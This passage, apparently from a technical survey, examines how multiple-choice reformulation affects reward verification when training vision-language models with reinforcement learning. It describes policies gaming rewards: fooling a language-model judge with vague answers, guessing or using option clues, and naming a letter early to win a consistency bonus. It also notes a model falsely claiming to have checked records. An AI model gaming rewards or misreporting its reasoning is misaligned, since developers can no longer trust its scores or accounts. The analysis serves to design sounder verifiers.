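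They also give examples of how a policy can fool a language-model judge. In pilot experiments, after more than 500 training steps, the policy answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges accepted these answers, which are more or less true but don't give the requested number. A verifier that required the marked answer to be a single number would have rejected both. A verifier that extracted any number from the text could still have accepted the first if the correct count was 0 or 10.

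The developers responded by building a separate checking module for each type of task, with shared functions for common steps such as reading the marked answer. They recommend testing each module on the kinds of output its task produces and revising the rules when a test fails. For a counting task, the test set could include "4", "four", "4.0" and "a correct number between 0 and 10", each with the verdict the developer wants.

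## Adding wrong options to make multiple-choice questions

Asking for an option letter avoids most problems with extracting and matching answers. The verifier needs no list of wordings, tolerance or judge, because the policy can only answer with one of a few letters. Options also make it possible to keep questions that exact matching would exclude. For example, Sarch and colleagues discarded "isosceles triangle", but if it were option B, the only correct answer would be "B". The converter already has the question and the correct answer, so it only has to write the wrong options.

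*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) shows how often exact matching can reject correct answers. GPT-4o scored 32% under the official scoring rules of VQAv2, and 88% after people corrected the marking. The rules had rejected "Two sinks." where the reference answer was "2", and "Streetlights" where it was "street lights". Requiring a boxed answer and improving normalization would fix many such cases, so the 32% score overstates the need for multiple-choice options.

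The main alternative to adding options is a language-model judge. *VisionThink* (2025) used one to train a model on 130,000 general visual questions. But scores depend on which judge is used. On a benchmark with long answers, Zhang and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o scored the same responses 6% higher than another did.

### How AutoConverter writes distractors

Zhang and colleagues released their own converter, AutoConverter, in January 2025. It keeps the original question and answer and adds three distractors. Every step is a call to GPT-4o with its own instructions:

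1. **Proposers.** Five proposers receive the image, the question and the correct answer. Each writes distractors for one type of error: misunderstood concepts, misread images, faulty reasoning, mishandled data or bias in the question. They also give a rationale for each distractor.
2. **Reviewer.** The reviewer comments on how plausible each distractor is. The proposers then revise their distractors and drop any that are too close to the correct answer.
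3. **Selector.** The selector picks the three most difficult distractors.
4. **Evaluator.** The evaluator compares them with the correct answer and gives the question a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means strong confidence that only one option is correct.
5. **Refiner.** If the score is below 4, the refiner rewrites the distractors using the evaluator's feedback. This can happen up to three times.

In one geometry problem, the task is to find the radius of a circle with diameter AB, given that AC is 8 inches and BC is 15 inches. Triangle ABC has a right angle at C, so AB is 17 inches and the radius is 8.5. AutoConverter's distractors are 17, 9.5 and 23, so a policy that doesn't halve the diameter will find its answer among the options and get no reward. GPT-4o with a one-line prompt produced 7.5, 10 and 12 instead. A policy that arrived at 17 would then have a sign of its mistake, because 17 isn't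 among the options.

The 23 is a weaker wrong option. According to the rationale, it is meant for a solver who adds 8 and 15 to get AB, but that solver would still halve the sum and get 11.5, which isn't one of the options.

### The test against human-written options

To compare AutoConverter with human question writers, Zhang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, and replaced the distractors. Models generally scored about the same or lower with the new ones. On MMMU, which draws on exams and textbooks, they also tested versions of the system with parts missing:

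| Source of the distractors | Evaluator's average score | Average accuracy of four models |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.59 | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o with a one-line prompt | 4.59 | 46.0% |
| AutoConverter | 4.69 | 40.7% |
| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 4.64 | 42.7% |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 4.28 | 37.8% |

AutoConverter clearly does better than the one-line prompt, but only about as well as people. Two of the four models scored slightly higher on its questions than on the human-written ones.

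The questions were hardest without the refiner, probably because more of the distractors were partly or wholly correct. Low accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of good distractors. The scores in the middle column are also weak evidence, because the refiner is designed to satisfy the same evaluator that assigns them. Human checks are more convincing. Annotators found errors in only 3% of the questions that scored 5, and about half of those errors were already in the original answers.

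### VMCBench, and what changes in training

Zhang and colleagues then applied AutoConverter to 9,450 questions from 20 datasets, 12 of them open-ended and eight already multiple-choice. Six doctoral students checked every question with a score below 5 and 1,101 of those with a 5:

| Evaluator's score | Questions | Share that annotators judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
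| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

They removed the faulty questions they found, and the remaining 9,018 became a benchmark called VMCBench. Nobody checked the other 7,050 questions with a score of 5. If 5% of those are faulty too, about 350 bad questions are still in the benchmark.

A few hundred bad questions matter little for evaluation, since they affect most models similarly, but in training each one can push the policy the wrong way. Suppose two options are defensible and the policy's eight rollouts split evenly between them. The four that chose the letter stored as the answer get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, although all eight may have read the image correctly. A difficulty filter would keep this question because its pass rate is 50%.

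Anyone converting a dataset for training should therefore be stricter than AutoConverter's refiner, which stops at a score of 4. Keeping only questions that score 5, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for future benchmarks, would discard 14% of the questions.

In text-only experiments, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) identifies distractor strength as a key factor in how well multiple-choice questions work. But the most difficult distractors may not be the best for training, because a question that the policy always gets wrong produces no gradient.

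Training also gives the policy time to learn the generator's habits, since it might see tens of thousands of questions from the same generator.

### From a paper's claims to four options

AutoConverter needs a dataset that already has answers. For figures in scientific papers, developers have often asked a vision-language model to write the question, options and answer together. *VeriSciQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked 100 items from ArXivQA, which was made this way, and found errors in 37. In 19 of the 37, the question or answer didn't match the figure.

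Their solution was to take the answers from what the papers' authors had written about their own figures:

1. A text-only model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the paragraphs that cite a figure and splits them into single claims, such as "The figure shows that accuracy rises by 20%."
2. The same model turns each claim into a question and a correct answer, or skips it if it is too vague.
3. GPT-4o receives the figure, caption, question and answer, and writes three distractors. For the claim about accuracy, these could be other percentages on the same axis.
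4. DeepSeek-V3 answers the finished question from the paragraphs. The question fails if the model chooses a different option or more than one.
5. Models try the question with the caption but without the figure. The question fails if they find the stored answer.
6. Another vision-language model, o4-mini, tries it three times with the figure and caption, and has to choose the stored answer at least twice.

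The process began with 680,877 claims from 44,345 papers. These produced 261,116 questions, of which 20,272 passed every check. Each surviving question took about 81 model calls.

Li and colleagues tested the data with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce stored answers, not reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,272 questions from different stages and averaged its scores on four sets of scientific questions. Training on unfiltered questions lowered the average by 0.37 points. Training on questions that passed only the checks done without the figure raised it by 0.24, and training on fully checked questions raised it by 2.05.

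So training on generated questions can be worse than no extra training. The size of the effect may differ in reinforcement learning, which reinforces a wrong stored answer only if the model picks it in some rollout, though with four options this will happen often.

### Distractors that need the image

If a question asks what the vehicle ahead is doing, and only one option mentions a vehicle, a model can answer without the picture. *WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a dataset about dangerous driving situations, has rules to prevent this. People wrote all the options, and every wrong option had to be close enough to the topic that a model couldn't rule it out from the text alone.

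Distractors also had to resemble the correct answer, with small changes to details such as color, number, position or movement. If the correct option is "A black vehicle is going straight", a distractor might be "A white vehicle is turning right". The writers checked that no distractor could count as correct, and a final reviewer rewrote all the options in one style. They aimed for questions on which existing models would score between 30% and 70%.

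The rules worked only partly. Without images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 39.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing and 62.4% on the image questions when it was shown the images. Simple tricks, such as choosing by punctuation or by overlap with the question's wording, scored between 23.4% and 26.0%. The model was presumably using its knowledge of what usually happens on roads, which is hard to prevent when the options are realistic.

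Yu and colleagues used these options only for validation and testing. They trained their models on open-ended answers, so their results don't show how the rules would affect a policy trained on the options.

### Questions with no reference answer

Some tasks, such as writing a story, have no correct answer to put among the options. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns these tasks into questions about which response is best. The method, VMR-RLVR, is text-only and could use any number of responses, but the experiments used two.

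About 20,000 prompts come from existing preference datasets, and each has one preferred and one rejected response. A program puts the two responses in random order, and the policy reasons about them and then boxes A or B. A rule checks the letter, so these questions need no reward model. The training set excludes questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

Choosing between responses is different from writing them, and in early runs the policy's responses became very short. To prevent this, training also included a small set of ordinary prompts for which the policy wrote its own responses and a reward model scored them. This part of the objective has a weight of 0.1.

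They compared VMR-RLVR with training on a reward model alone, using the average of seven benchmarks for chat, creative writing and following instructions:

| Starting model | Prompts for the reward model | Reward model alone | VMR-RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | General | 37.47 | 40.76 | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | From the preference data | 33.85 | 35.60 | 1.75 |
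| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General | 28.99 | 31.29 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | General | 37.92 | 38.42 | 0.50 |

The headline gain of 3.29 points is the largest of the four, but it reflects a change in prompts as well as in method. The run with the reward model alone used general prompts, while the VMR-RLVR run mostly used prompts from the preference data. When both used the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points. Nearly half of the 3.29 points comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model without built-in reasoning, hardly benefited.

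With two options, these questions are as easy to guess as yes/no questions. The stored letter also records a preference, so a policy can lose reward for reasonably disagreeing with it.

A visual version could show the photograph of the horse with two captions, one of which adds a white dog, and ask which is accurate. That question would have a factual answer, but it would more directly train the policy to recognize a good caption than to write one.

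### Defects of generated options

A distractor can also be a defensible answer. One MMMU question asks what a painting focuses on, and the stored answer is the "idea of Manifest Destiny". AutoConverter's distractors include a focus on the sublime in nature, with the rationale "Visually correct". A policy could reasonably choose that option from the picture. The human-written version has nearly the same distractor, so the problem isn't unique to generated options, but it is hard to avoid when distractors are meant to be as tempting as possible.

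The correct option can stand out because it comes from the dataset, while the distractors come from a model and may be written in a different style. A VMCBench question about a book on drawing blood asks "Who wrote this book?" and offers John D. Smith, Ruth E. McCall BS MT(ASCP), Michael A. Johnson and Emily J. Brown. Only the correct option includes professional qualifications, so a reader can pick it without seeing the cover. A correct option that is a full sentence among single words also stands out. The final rewrite in WaymoQA is meant to remove such differences.

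Making the distractors more similar can create another clue. The options for the title of a second book are:

- Cracking the PSAT/NMSQT, 2013 Edition (College Test Preparation)
- Cracking the SAT, 2013 Edition (College Test Preparation)
- Crushing the PSAT/NMSQT, 2013 Edition
- Cracking the PSAT, 2014 Edition (College Test Preparation)

"Cracking", "PSAT", "2013" and "College Test Preparation" each appear in three of the four options, but only the first option contains them all. The first option is the correct answer, and the generator made the other three by altering it. A policy could therefore learn to choose the option that has the most in common with the others.

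**Uneven letter positions.** If C is the stored answer to 40% of the questions, a policy that always answers C earns 40% of the available reward without using the image or the question. Li and colleagues shuffle the options so each letter is correct equally often. Shuffling is easy, but the converter has to check for options such as "both A and B", whose meaning depends on the order.

**Some questions have no single correct answer.** Asked what mood the photograph of the horse conveys, one person might say "peaceful" and another "weary". Adding options and storing "peaceful" as the answer makes the question checkable, but the verifier then rewards agreement with one person's or one model's impression. Shuffling or rewriting the options can't fix this, because the problem is in the question. *VisionThink* removed subjective questions without a unique answer from its training data, even though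 it had a judge that could have graded the responses.

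## How options let a model earn reward without solving the question

Multiple-choice options make an answer easy to check, but they also put the correct answer in the prompt. A policy that can't solve the question may still choose the right option, and the verifier gives it the same reward as if it had solved the question.

### What a guess earns

If the policy can't identify what the horse is carrying and picks one of four options at random in each of eight rollouts, all eight guesses will be wrong only about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). The other 90% of groups will contain at least one correct answer.

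| Correct guesses out of eight | Chance | Advantage of each correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | no gradient |
| 1 | 27% | +2.65 |
| 2 | 31% | +1.73 |
| 3 | 21% | +1.29 |
| 4 or more | 11% | +1.00 or less |

With options, the question nearly always changes the policy's weights, even though no rollout has identified the hay. The open-answer version would probably give no gradient. Adding more options reduces the problem slowly, and with ten options, 57% of groups still contain a correct guess.

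Much of the effect of rewarding guesses is noise. If a guess is unrelated to the reasoning before it, the update makes that reasoning more likely about as often as it makes it less likely, and these effects roughly cancel over many questions. But training consistently reinforces habits that improve the odds of guessing correctly. If the model answers that the picture is too blurred to judge, it always gets 0, while if it picks a letter anyway, it gets 1 a quarter of the time, so training favors picking a letter. Training also favors ruling out absurd options, choosing the most detailed one, and any other habit that raises accuracy above 25%.

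### Guessing and elimination

Guo, Ge and colleagues separate random guessing from elimination in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, a text-only study from March 2026. They define the probability of a spurious reward as the chance that the reasoning is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the policy then picks the correct option anyway. They model the second factor as

$$\Pr[\text{correct option} \mid \text{wrong reasoning}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

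Here *n* is the number of options, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing. The term *s* depends on the distractors and is the chance that wrong reasoning leads to the correct option when the policy isn't guessing at random.

For the policy that mistakes hay for straw, *s* is close to 1 when the distractors are firewood, bricks and barrels. If the converter replaces "bricks" with "straw", the policy will choose straw, and *s* falls to nearly 0. The policy makes the same mistake in both versions, but the first version still rewards it.

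Suppose that λ is 0.5, *s* is 0.7 and there are four options. Wrong reasoning then earns the reward 47.5% of the time. Increasing the options to ten, with *s* unchanged, lowers this to 40%. Keeping four options but lowering *s* to 0.2 with better distractors reduces it to 22.5%.

The formula is more useful for reasoning about the effect of options than for measuring it, because many combinations of λ and *s* give the same observed rate. It also assumes guesses are spread evenly over the options. A policy that prefers the letter C violates this assumption, but its guesses still succeed with average probability 1/*n* if each letter is correct equally often.

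### How often right answers come with wrong reasoning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, checked by hand how often a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose the correct option after unfaithful reasoning. They took 100 correctly answered multiple-choice questions from each of six benchmarks and compared the model's reasoning with published solutions. On average, the reasoning was unfaithful in 25 of the 100, ranging from 11 on ScienceQA to 64 on MathVision. The model's overall accuracy on MathVision was only 24.1%, so luck presumably accounts for many of its correct answers there.

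In another test, the model continued partial responses several times from the point where they were cut off. The continuations often ended in different options, so the reasoning up to that point hadn't settled the answer.

The opposite mistake, correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter, can be more common. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Video-R1-7B combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases on MMVU, a video benchmark, and wrong reasoning with a correct answer in only 2.5%. Those 2.5% make up about 4% of the model's correct answers, far below Wang and colleagues' 25%. The gap probably reflects differences in the tasks and in how strictly each group judged the reasoning.

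The two groups also disagree about how the verifier should score a response with correct reasoning but the wrong letter. Guo and colleagues think it should receive a reward of 0 because the policy failed to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues object that the negative advantage also suppresses the sound reasoning. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so a negative advantage discourages both the wrong letter and the reasoning.

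Open-answer questions don't fully prevent mismatches between a model's reasoning and its final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes frequent cases, in training on a dataset with both open-answer and multiple-choice questions (ViRL), where the final answer was correct but the reasoning supported another conclusion or didn't justify the answer.

### How much the options give away

Liu and colleagues, who developed ReVeL, tested how existing models use options. They added five distractors to each question in SimpleQA, a text-only set of factual questions, and in its visual counterpart, VisualSimpleQA. If a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among six options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

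$$\text{Acc}_{\text{bound}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{open}} + \frac{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{open}}}{6}$$

where Acc_open is its accuracy without options. A model that gets 40% of the open questions right should therefore get about 50% with options. The models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, consistently scored above this bound on both sets, so random guessing can't explain the whole gain.

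The rest might come from clues in the options, as one of their text-only examples suggests. Asked without options when a resolution was introduced in the South Dakota legislature, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrongly answered February 18, 2021. With options, it correctly chose February 24, 2022, and claimed to have checked the legislature's records. Of the six dates offered, five were in February, five were in 2022, and two fell on the 24th. As with the title of the PSAT book, only the correct option had all three features, so a model could find it by comparing the options, though the example doesn't prove that this one did.

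**None of the above.** Liu and colleagues also removed the correct option, moved the wrong ones up, and put "None of the above" at the end. In one case, a model reasoned its way to "forest", which was no longer available, and then answered "C. home". They measured how often reasoning and answer disagreed in this way on MMMU:

| Model | Original options | With "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 17.6% | 54.1% |
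| InternVL3-8B | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.9% | 63.8% |

They summarize this as a rise from 18% to 50%, although the four models in the table average about 56% after the change. The percentages cover only questions that a model got right with the original options and wrong with "None of the above". They exclude cases where a model reasoned correctly and then chose "None of the above", so they overstate how often models fail this way across all questions. They do show that many of these failures came after the reasoning, when the model had to choose an option.

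After the change, models often chose the letter that had originally been correct. On MMMU, eight models did so 30.6% to 42.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't give the denominator. If they counted only wrong answers to four-option questions, chance alone would produce about 25% to 33%, so these results are weak evidence that the models favored the old letter. The text-only results on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, are stronger evidence. Three models reused the letter 28.5% to 36.2% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. These models may have memorized the benchmark's answers, which would be a problem with contaminated test data more than with options.

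Options can also shape the reasoning. A model that could choose "egg tempera" described a painting's matte finish and delicate colors as typical of egg tempera. Without that option, it described the texture and detail of the same painting as typical of oil paint. In both responses, the model seems to have picked an option first and then found reasons for it.

### Recognition is also knowledge

One reply is that recognizing an answer takes knowledge, even if the model couldn't have produced the answer without options. A policy that rules out bricks and barrels because the material on the horse looks dry and yellow has used the image. Guo and colleagues argue that good distractors train a model to tell easily confused concepts apart, and the converter loses this signal by deleting them.

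This is a fair objection to treating every point above the guessing bound as cheating. Accuracy with options measures partial knowledge that an open-answer question would score as 0. But the objection doesn't apply to the legislature dates, where a reader who knew nothing about the subject could work out the answer from the options. The model's intended use also matters. People who ask about a photograph rarely supply four possible answers, so a policy that can recognize "hay" but can't produce the word will be less useful than its reward suggests.

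The objection is strongest when the distractors differ from the answer in something visible in the picture, because the model then has to look at it to eliminate them. If they differ only in style or plausibility, the model can earn reward by eliminating them without using the picture.

### The same question in another form

Options can also make a model miss answers it would otherwise get right. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in existing models without training them by reinforcement learning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in open form and asked them again as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a general visual question answering benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V each answered at least one of the new versions incorrectly for more than 15% of these questions. On another benchmark, questions about counting and spatial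 relations were among the worst affected for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Some of these failures would occur anyway, since a model that gets a question right once may get it wrong when asked again. So Fan and colleagues also examined the models' attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input influences the output. For open-answer questions on GQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed 19% of its attention to the part of the image with the relevant object, compared with about 13% for multiple-choice questions and about 12% for yes/no questions.

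To test whether this affected accuracy, they raised the model's attention to the relevant region when it answered multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on GQA and by 2.9 points on V*, a benchmark that requires finding small details. Attention therefore affects accuracy, but these gains are too small to support their claim that it is the main cause of the inconsistency. In training, the verifier wouldn't correct how the model attends to the image, because it checks only the letter of the chosen option.

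Even the punctuation around the options can change the result. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five datasets in 48 layouts, combining four kinds of label (such as A/B/C/D and 1/2/3/4), four kinds of punctuation after the label and three ways of separating the options. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OV ranked first in one layout and second to last in another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points.

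The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it, caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" the model must output never appears in the question. In layouts where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and by 18.3% for Qwen2-VL, but rose slightly for Qwen2.5-VL. But layout still affects newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7% on V* depending on the layout, and GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8%.

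Anyone converting a dataset should therefore check how the policy's tokenizer splits the option labels. If every training question has the same awkward layout, the policy will presumably learn to handle it, and its reward will rise even if it hasn't become any better at reading images. Using several layouts would make this less likely.

Rosenthal and colleagues also compared model rankings with and without options, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 on V*, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA, where the two rankings were almost unrelated. The exact values are uncertain because the comparison included only seven models. They conclude that multiple-choice scores measure both visual reasoning and the ability to select an option.

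### Shuffled and circular options

Shuffling the options once, when building the dataset, stops a policy from earning extra reward by always choosing C, but you still can't tell whether a particular answer was a guess. For evaluation, *MMBench* (2023) introduced a stricter procedure, circular evaluation. The model answers a four-option question four times, with the options shifted by one place each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. Random guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time instead of 25%, and a model that always answers C scores zero. The program can stop at the first wrong answer, so it usually needs less than four times the compute.

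In *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024), circular evaluation lowered the accuracy of several older models by 16.9% to 30.4% in relative terms. Ordinary guessing would explain much of this drop, which the paper takes as a sign that the models relied on the positions of the options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 70% in a normal four-option test and about 60% in a circular one, a relative fall of 14% without any preference for a position.

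*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), a text-only study, shuffled the options in a set of medical questions once, and accuracy changed by less than one point on average for every model. This is consistent with the circular results, because a single shuffle can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, leaving the total unchanged, whereas circular evaluation counts every such change against the model.

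A circular test could also serve as a training reward. If a rollout had to be right in all four option orders, only 3% of groups of eight rollouts that guess would contain a success, instead of 90%. But the policy would have to answer each question up to four times per rollout.

Huang and colleagues developed a cheaper version called ACRE. After the policy has reasoned and answered, the program shuffles the options and asks for a second answer based on the same reasoning. It then adds a bonus to the usual reward:

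| Outcome | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Both answers are correct | 1 |
| Only one is correct | 0.9 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3 |
| The answers are wrong in different ways | 0 |

These values do little to discourage lucky guesses. A policy that guesses right the first time and wrong the second loses only 0.1. The bonus does more for a policy that reasons well but picks the wrong letter at first, since it can still earn 0.9 for the second answer. This fits the finding that this mistake was the more common one on MMVU.

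ACRE raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and by 1.5 points on two mathematics benchmarks, but one measured run took 24% more GPU time than GRPO. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues had used MMVU to choose the bonus values, so tuning may explain part of that gain.

Wang and colleagues' Self-Consistency Sampling cuts off roughly the last fifth of a response, adds slight noise to the image, and has the policy finish the response several times. The reward is higher when the policy gives fewer different answers. Average accuracy rose by 7.7 points with RLOO but by only 0.9 points with GRPO, which had started from a much higher score. Both algorithms compare rollouts on the same question. The number of correct answers with unfaithful reasoning fell from 25 to 21.2 per 100, so most of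 these cases remained.

A policy could also earn the consistency reward by naming a letter before the point where the response is cut. Every continuation would then probably repeat that letter, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

Shuffling and resampling do little about models that reach the answer by elimination. An implausible option such as "bricks" is as easy to rule out in position D as in position A, and a policy that eliminates the same weak distractors every time will look consistent.

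### Stronger distractors

The remedy for elimination is to write distractors that the policy finds hard to reject. Guo and colleagues measure the strength of a distractor by how often a model falls for it:

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{wrong answers that choose distractor } j}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

If a model answers the question about the horse eight times and is wrong five times, choosing straw three times and firewood twice, straw has a strength of 0.6, firewood 0.4 and barrels 0.

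They first tested whether strength matters by reducing ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro to two options, the correct answer and one distractor. They trained two text-only models on these questions and tested them on questions with all ten options:

| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest for the model itself | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| A random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
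| The strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| The strongest for the model itself | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Weak distractors clearly hurt training. The models soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, so those questions provided no gradient, and the models' responses became shorter. Choosing the strongest distractor beat a random choice by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on a test of 1,413 questions. Training with all ten options gave better results, 58.6% and 50.1%, partly because the number of options then matched the test.

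Guo and colleagues then built a method called iterative distractor curation, which keeps the stem and the correct answer and improves the distractors over seven rounds:

1. **Measure.** The model answers the question several times. Distractors that it never chooses lose their place.
2. **Fill.** A language model writes replacements for the empty places. A replacement stays only if the model chooses it at least once.
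3. **Replace.** Once all the places are full, the language model writes one new distractor per round. It takes the place of the weakest one if its measured strength is higher.
4. **Check.** A language model compares new distractors with the correct answer and rejects any that mean the same thing.
5. **Select.** From all the rounds, the program takes the version with the most effective distractors, and among those the one with the lowest pass rate. Original distractors fill any places that are still empty.

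The model being trained can write the distractors itself, and the results are about as good as when larger models write them. For about 10,000 medical questions, the whole process took around 1.5 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training that followed.

Qwen2-7B averaged 42.6% across five medical benchmarks after training on the improved questions and 40.9% after training on the original options. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 51.9% and 49.5%. The gains of more than three points in the paper's summary are relative to the untrained models.

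To measure whether spurious rewards had become rarer, researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the answers and reasoning in a sample of responses, and people verified its judgments. In 200 pairs of responses to medical questions, the rate of spurious rewards fell from 0.260 with the original distractors to 0.110 with the improved ones. In another 400 pairs, increasing the number of options from two to ten lowered the rate from 0.241 to 0.095. If all the spurious rewards had come from random guessing, the rate should have fallen to about 0.05, assuming the reasoning was wrong equally often. The higher observed rate suggests that the model also reached some answers by eliminating options.

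The strength estimates can be noisy. A distractor that the model chooses 10% of the time has a 43% chance of not being chosen in any of eight answers, in which case it would seem to have no effect. Noise may also explain the result in the paper's worked example, a question about heart murmurs. The model initially answered it correctly every time, and the process eventually produced three replacement distractors that reportedly made it harder. These are word for word the same as the three original distractors. Either the paper printed the wrong originals, or the measured increase in difficulty was due to chance in sampling.

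A bigger risk, as with AutoConverter, is that a tempting distractor is also correct. The language model produced at least one distractor equivalent to the correct answer for 222 of 5,000 medical questions checked (4.44%), such as "Thiamine" where the answer was "Vitamin B1". The equivalence check caught these, but it is instructed to reject only options with exactly the same meaning as the answer. A defensible option with a different meaning can pass, and because good models will often choose it, the process will rate it as a strong distractor and keep it.

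With images, a text-only check would miss even more. For the photograph of the horse, it might accept both "dried grass" and "a wooden frame" as different from "hay". Only a check with access to the picture could determine whether the load also includes a wooden frame.

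## Removing the options from multiple-choice questions

The obvious way to stop a policy from guessing among the options is to delete them and store the text of the correct one as the answer. This takes almost no work for some datasets. Several projects did it with Geometry3K, and Fan and colleagues used rules to do it with V*, where a typical question asks for the color of an object.

Many question stems don't work alone because their writers relied on the options to show what kind of answer they wanted. Liu and colleagues, who released ReVeL in November 2025, used a language model to check how many questions still make sense without options. The share was only 44.1% for the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set and 48.9% for 1,000 questions sampled from the text-only MMLU-Pro.

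### Four obstacles

The unusable questions mostly follow four patterns:

| Obstacle | Stem without its options | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the options | Which of the following statements are true? | There are no statements to choose from. |
| Unfinished sentence | The letter E in the diagram represents… | "A leaf" and "the part that makes food" both complete it. |
| Subjective question | What mood does the photograph convey? | People disagree, and the options only hid this. |
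| Several true answers | What is on the road? | A horse, a load of hay and two people are all correct. |

Liu and colleagues filter questions in two stages. They first reject stems that are incomplete, subjective or too vague, including negative ones such as "Which of these is NOT…". They then have a model list every answer that could be correct without the options, and reject the question if two of them differ in meaning. Any question that needs a calculation or a count passes the second stage automatically, so it won't catch a missing unit or an unstated level of precision.

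In a hand-checked sample, the filter kept bad questions and rejected good ones at a rate of 2% each on MMMU and 4% each on MMLU-Pro. A stricter human check suggests that the usable share of MMLU-Pro may be lower than 48.9%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study, also began with a model filter, which kept about 5,500 of the benchmark's 12,000 questions. Two people then examined 800 of these, spread evenly over the subjects. Only 493 were judged by both people to be specific enough and to have one correct answer.

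Filtering also changes which subjects a dataset covers. Questions with numeric answers usually pass the filter, but Chandak and colleagues lost many of their questions on law, psychology and history. Someone who only deletes the options and filters the results will therefore get a smaller training set, weighted towards mathematics and engineering.

### How ReVeL rewrites a question

ReVeL, short for "Rewrite and Verify by LLM", repairs questions that plain deletion would spoil:

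1. **Triage.** Rules pick out the questions with numeric answers. A language model sorts the rest into keyword answers, open answers and questions that depend on their options.
2. **Rewriting.** A language model rewrites each question under instructions for its type. It keeps the background information and changes only what the question asks for.
3. **Verification.** Rules check the numbers, keywords and true/false lists. A language-model judge checks the open answers.

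Liu and colleagues give an example of each type:

| Type | Original question and correct option | What the new question asks for | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Find a refrigeration system's coefficient of performance and the power it needs. C. 4.87, 30.8 kW | The same two values, with power in kilowatts, separated by a comma | 4.87, 30.8 |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? C. BMW | The manufacturer, as before | "BMW", "Bayerische Motoren Werke" or "BMW AG" |
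| Open answer | Goya created this work while… C. working as the court painter to the king of Spain | The professional position Goya held at the time | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain |
| Per-option | Predict what the car carrying the camera will do. A. It is steering right and driving fast. | A true/false judgment on each of the statements A to E | True, False, False, False, False |

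For numeric answers, the rewriting rule moves the units into the question and states the order of the values. This keeps answers with two values, which Sarch and colleagues' rules for Vero-600K discard. Removing the options also removes a shortcut. In a question about a refrigeration system with a 150 kW cooling load, each option pairs a coefficient of performance with a power, which should equal the load divided by the coefficient. Only option C fits, with 4.87 and 30.8. The other two pair 4.07 with 31.8 and 4.97 with 33.8. A policy could therefore find C by division, without using any facts about refrigerants.

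The same example shows that keeping the background unchanged can preserve errors. The printed question puts the evaporator, the cold part of the system, at 212°C, almost certainly a misprint for −12°C, which gives the stored answer. A policy could still earn the reward by division when the options were present, but without them it has to detect the misprint and guess the intended temperature. As with the wrong arc in the Geometry3K circle problem, somebody has to solve the converted question to find the error.

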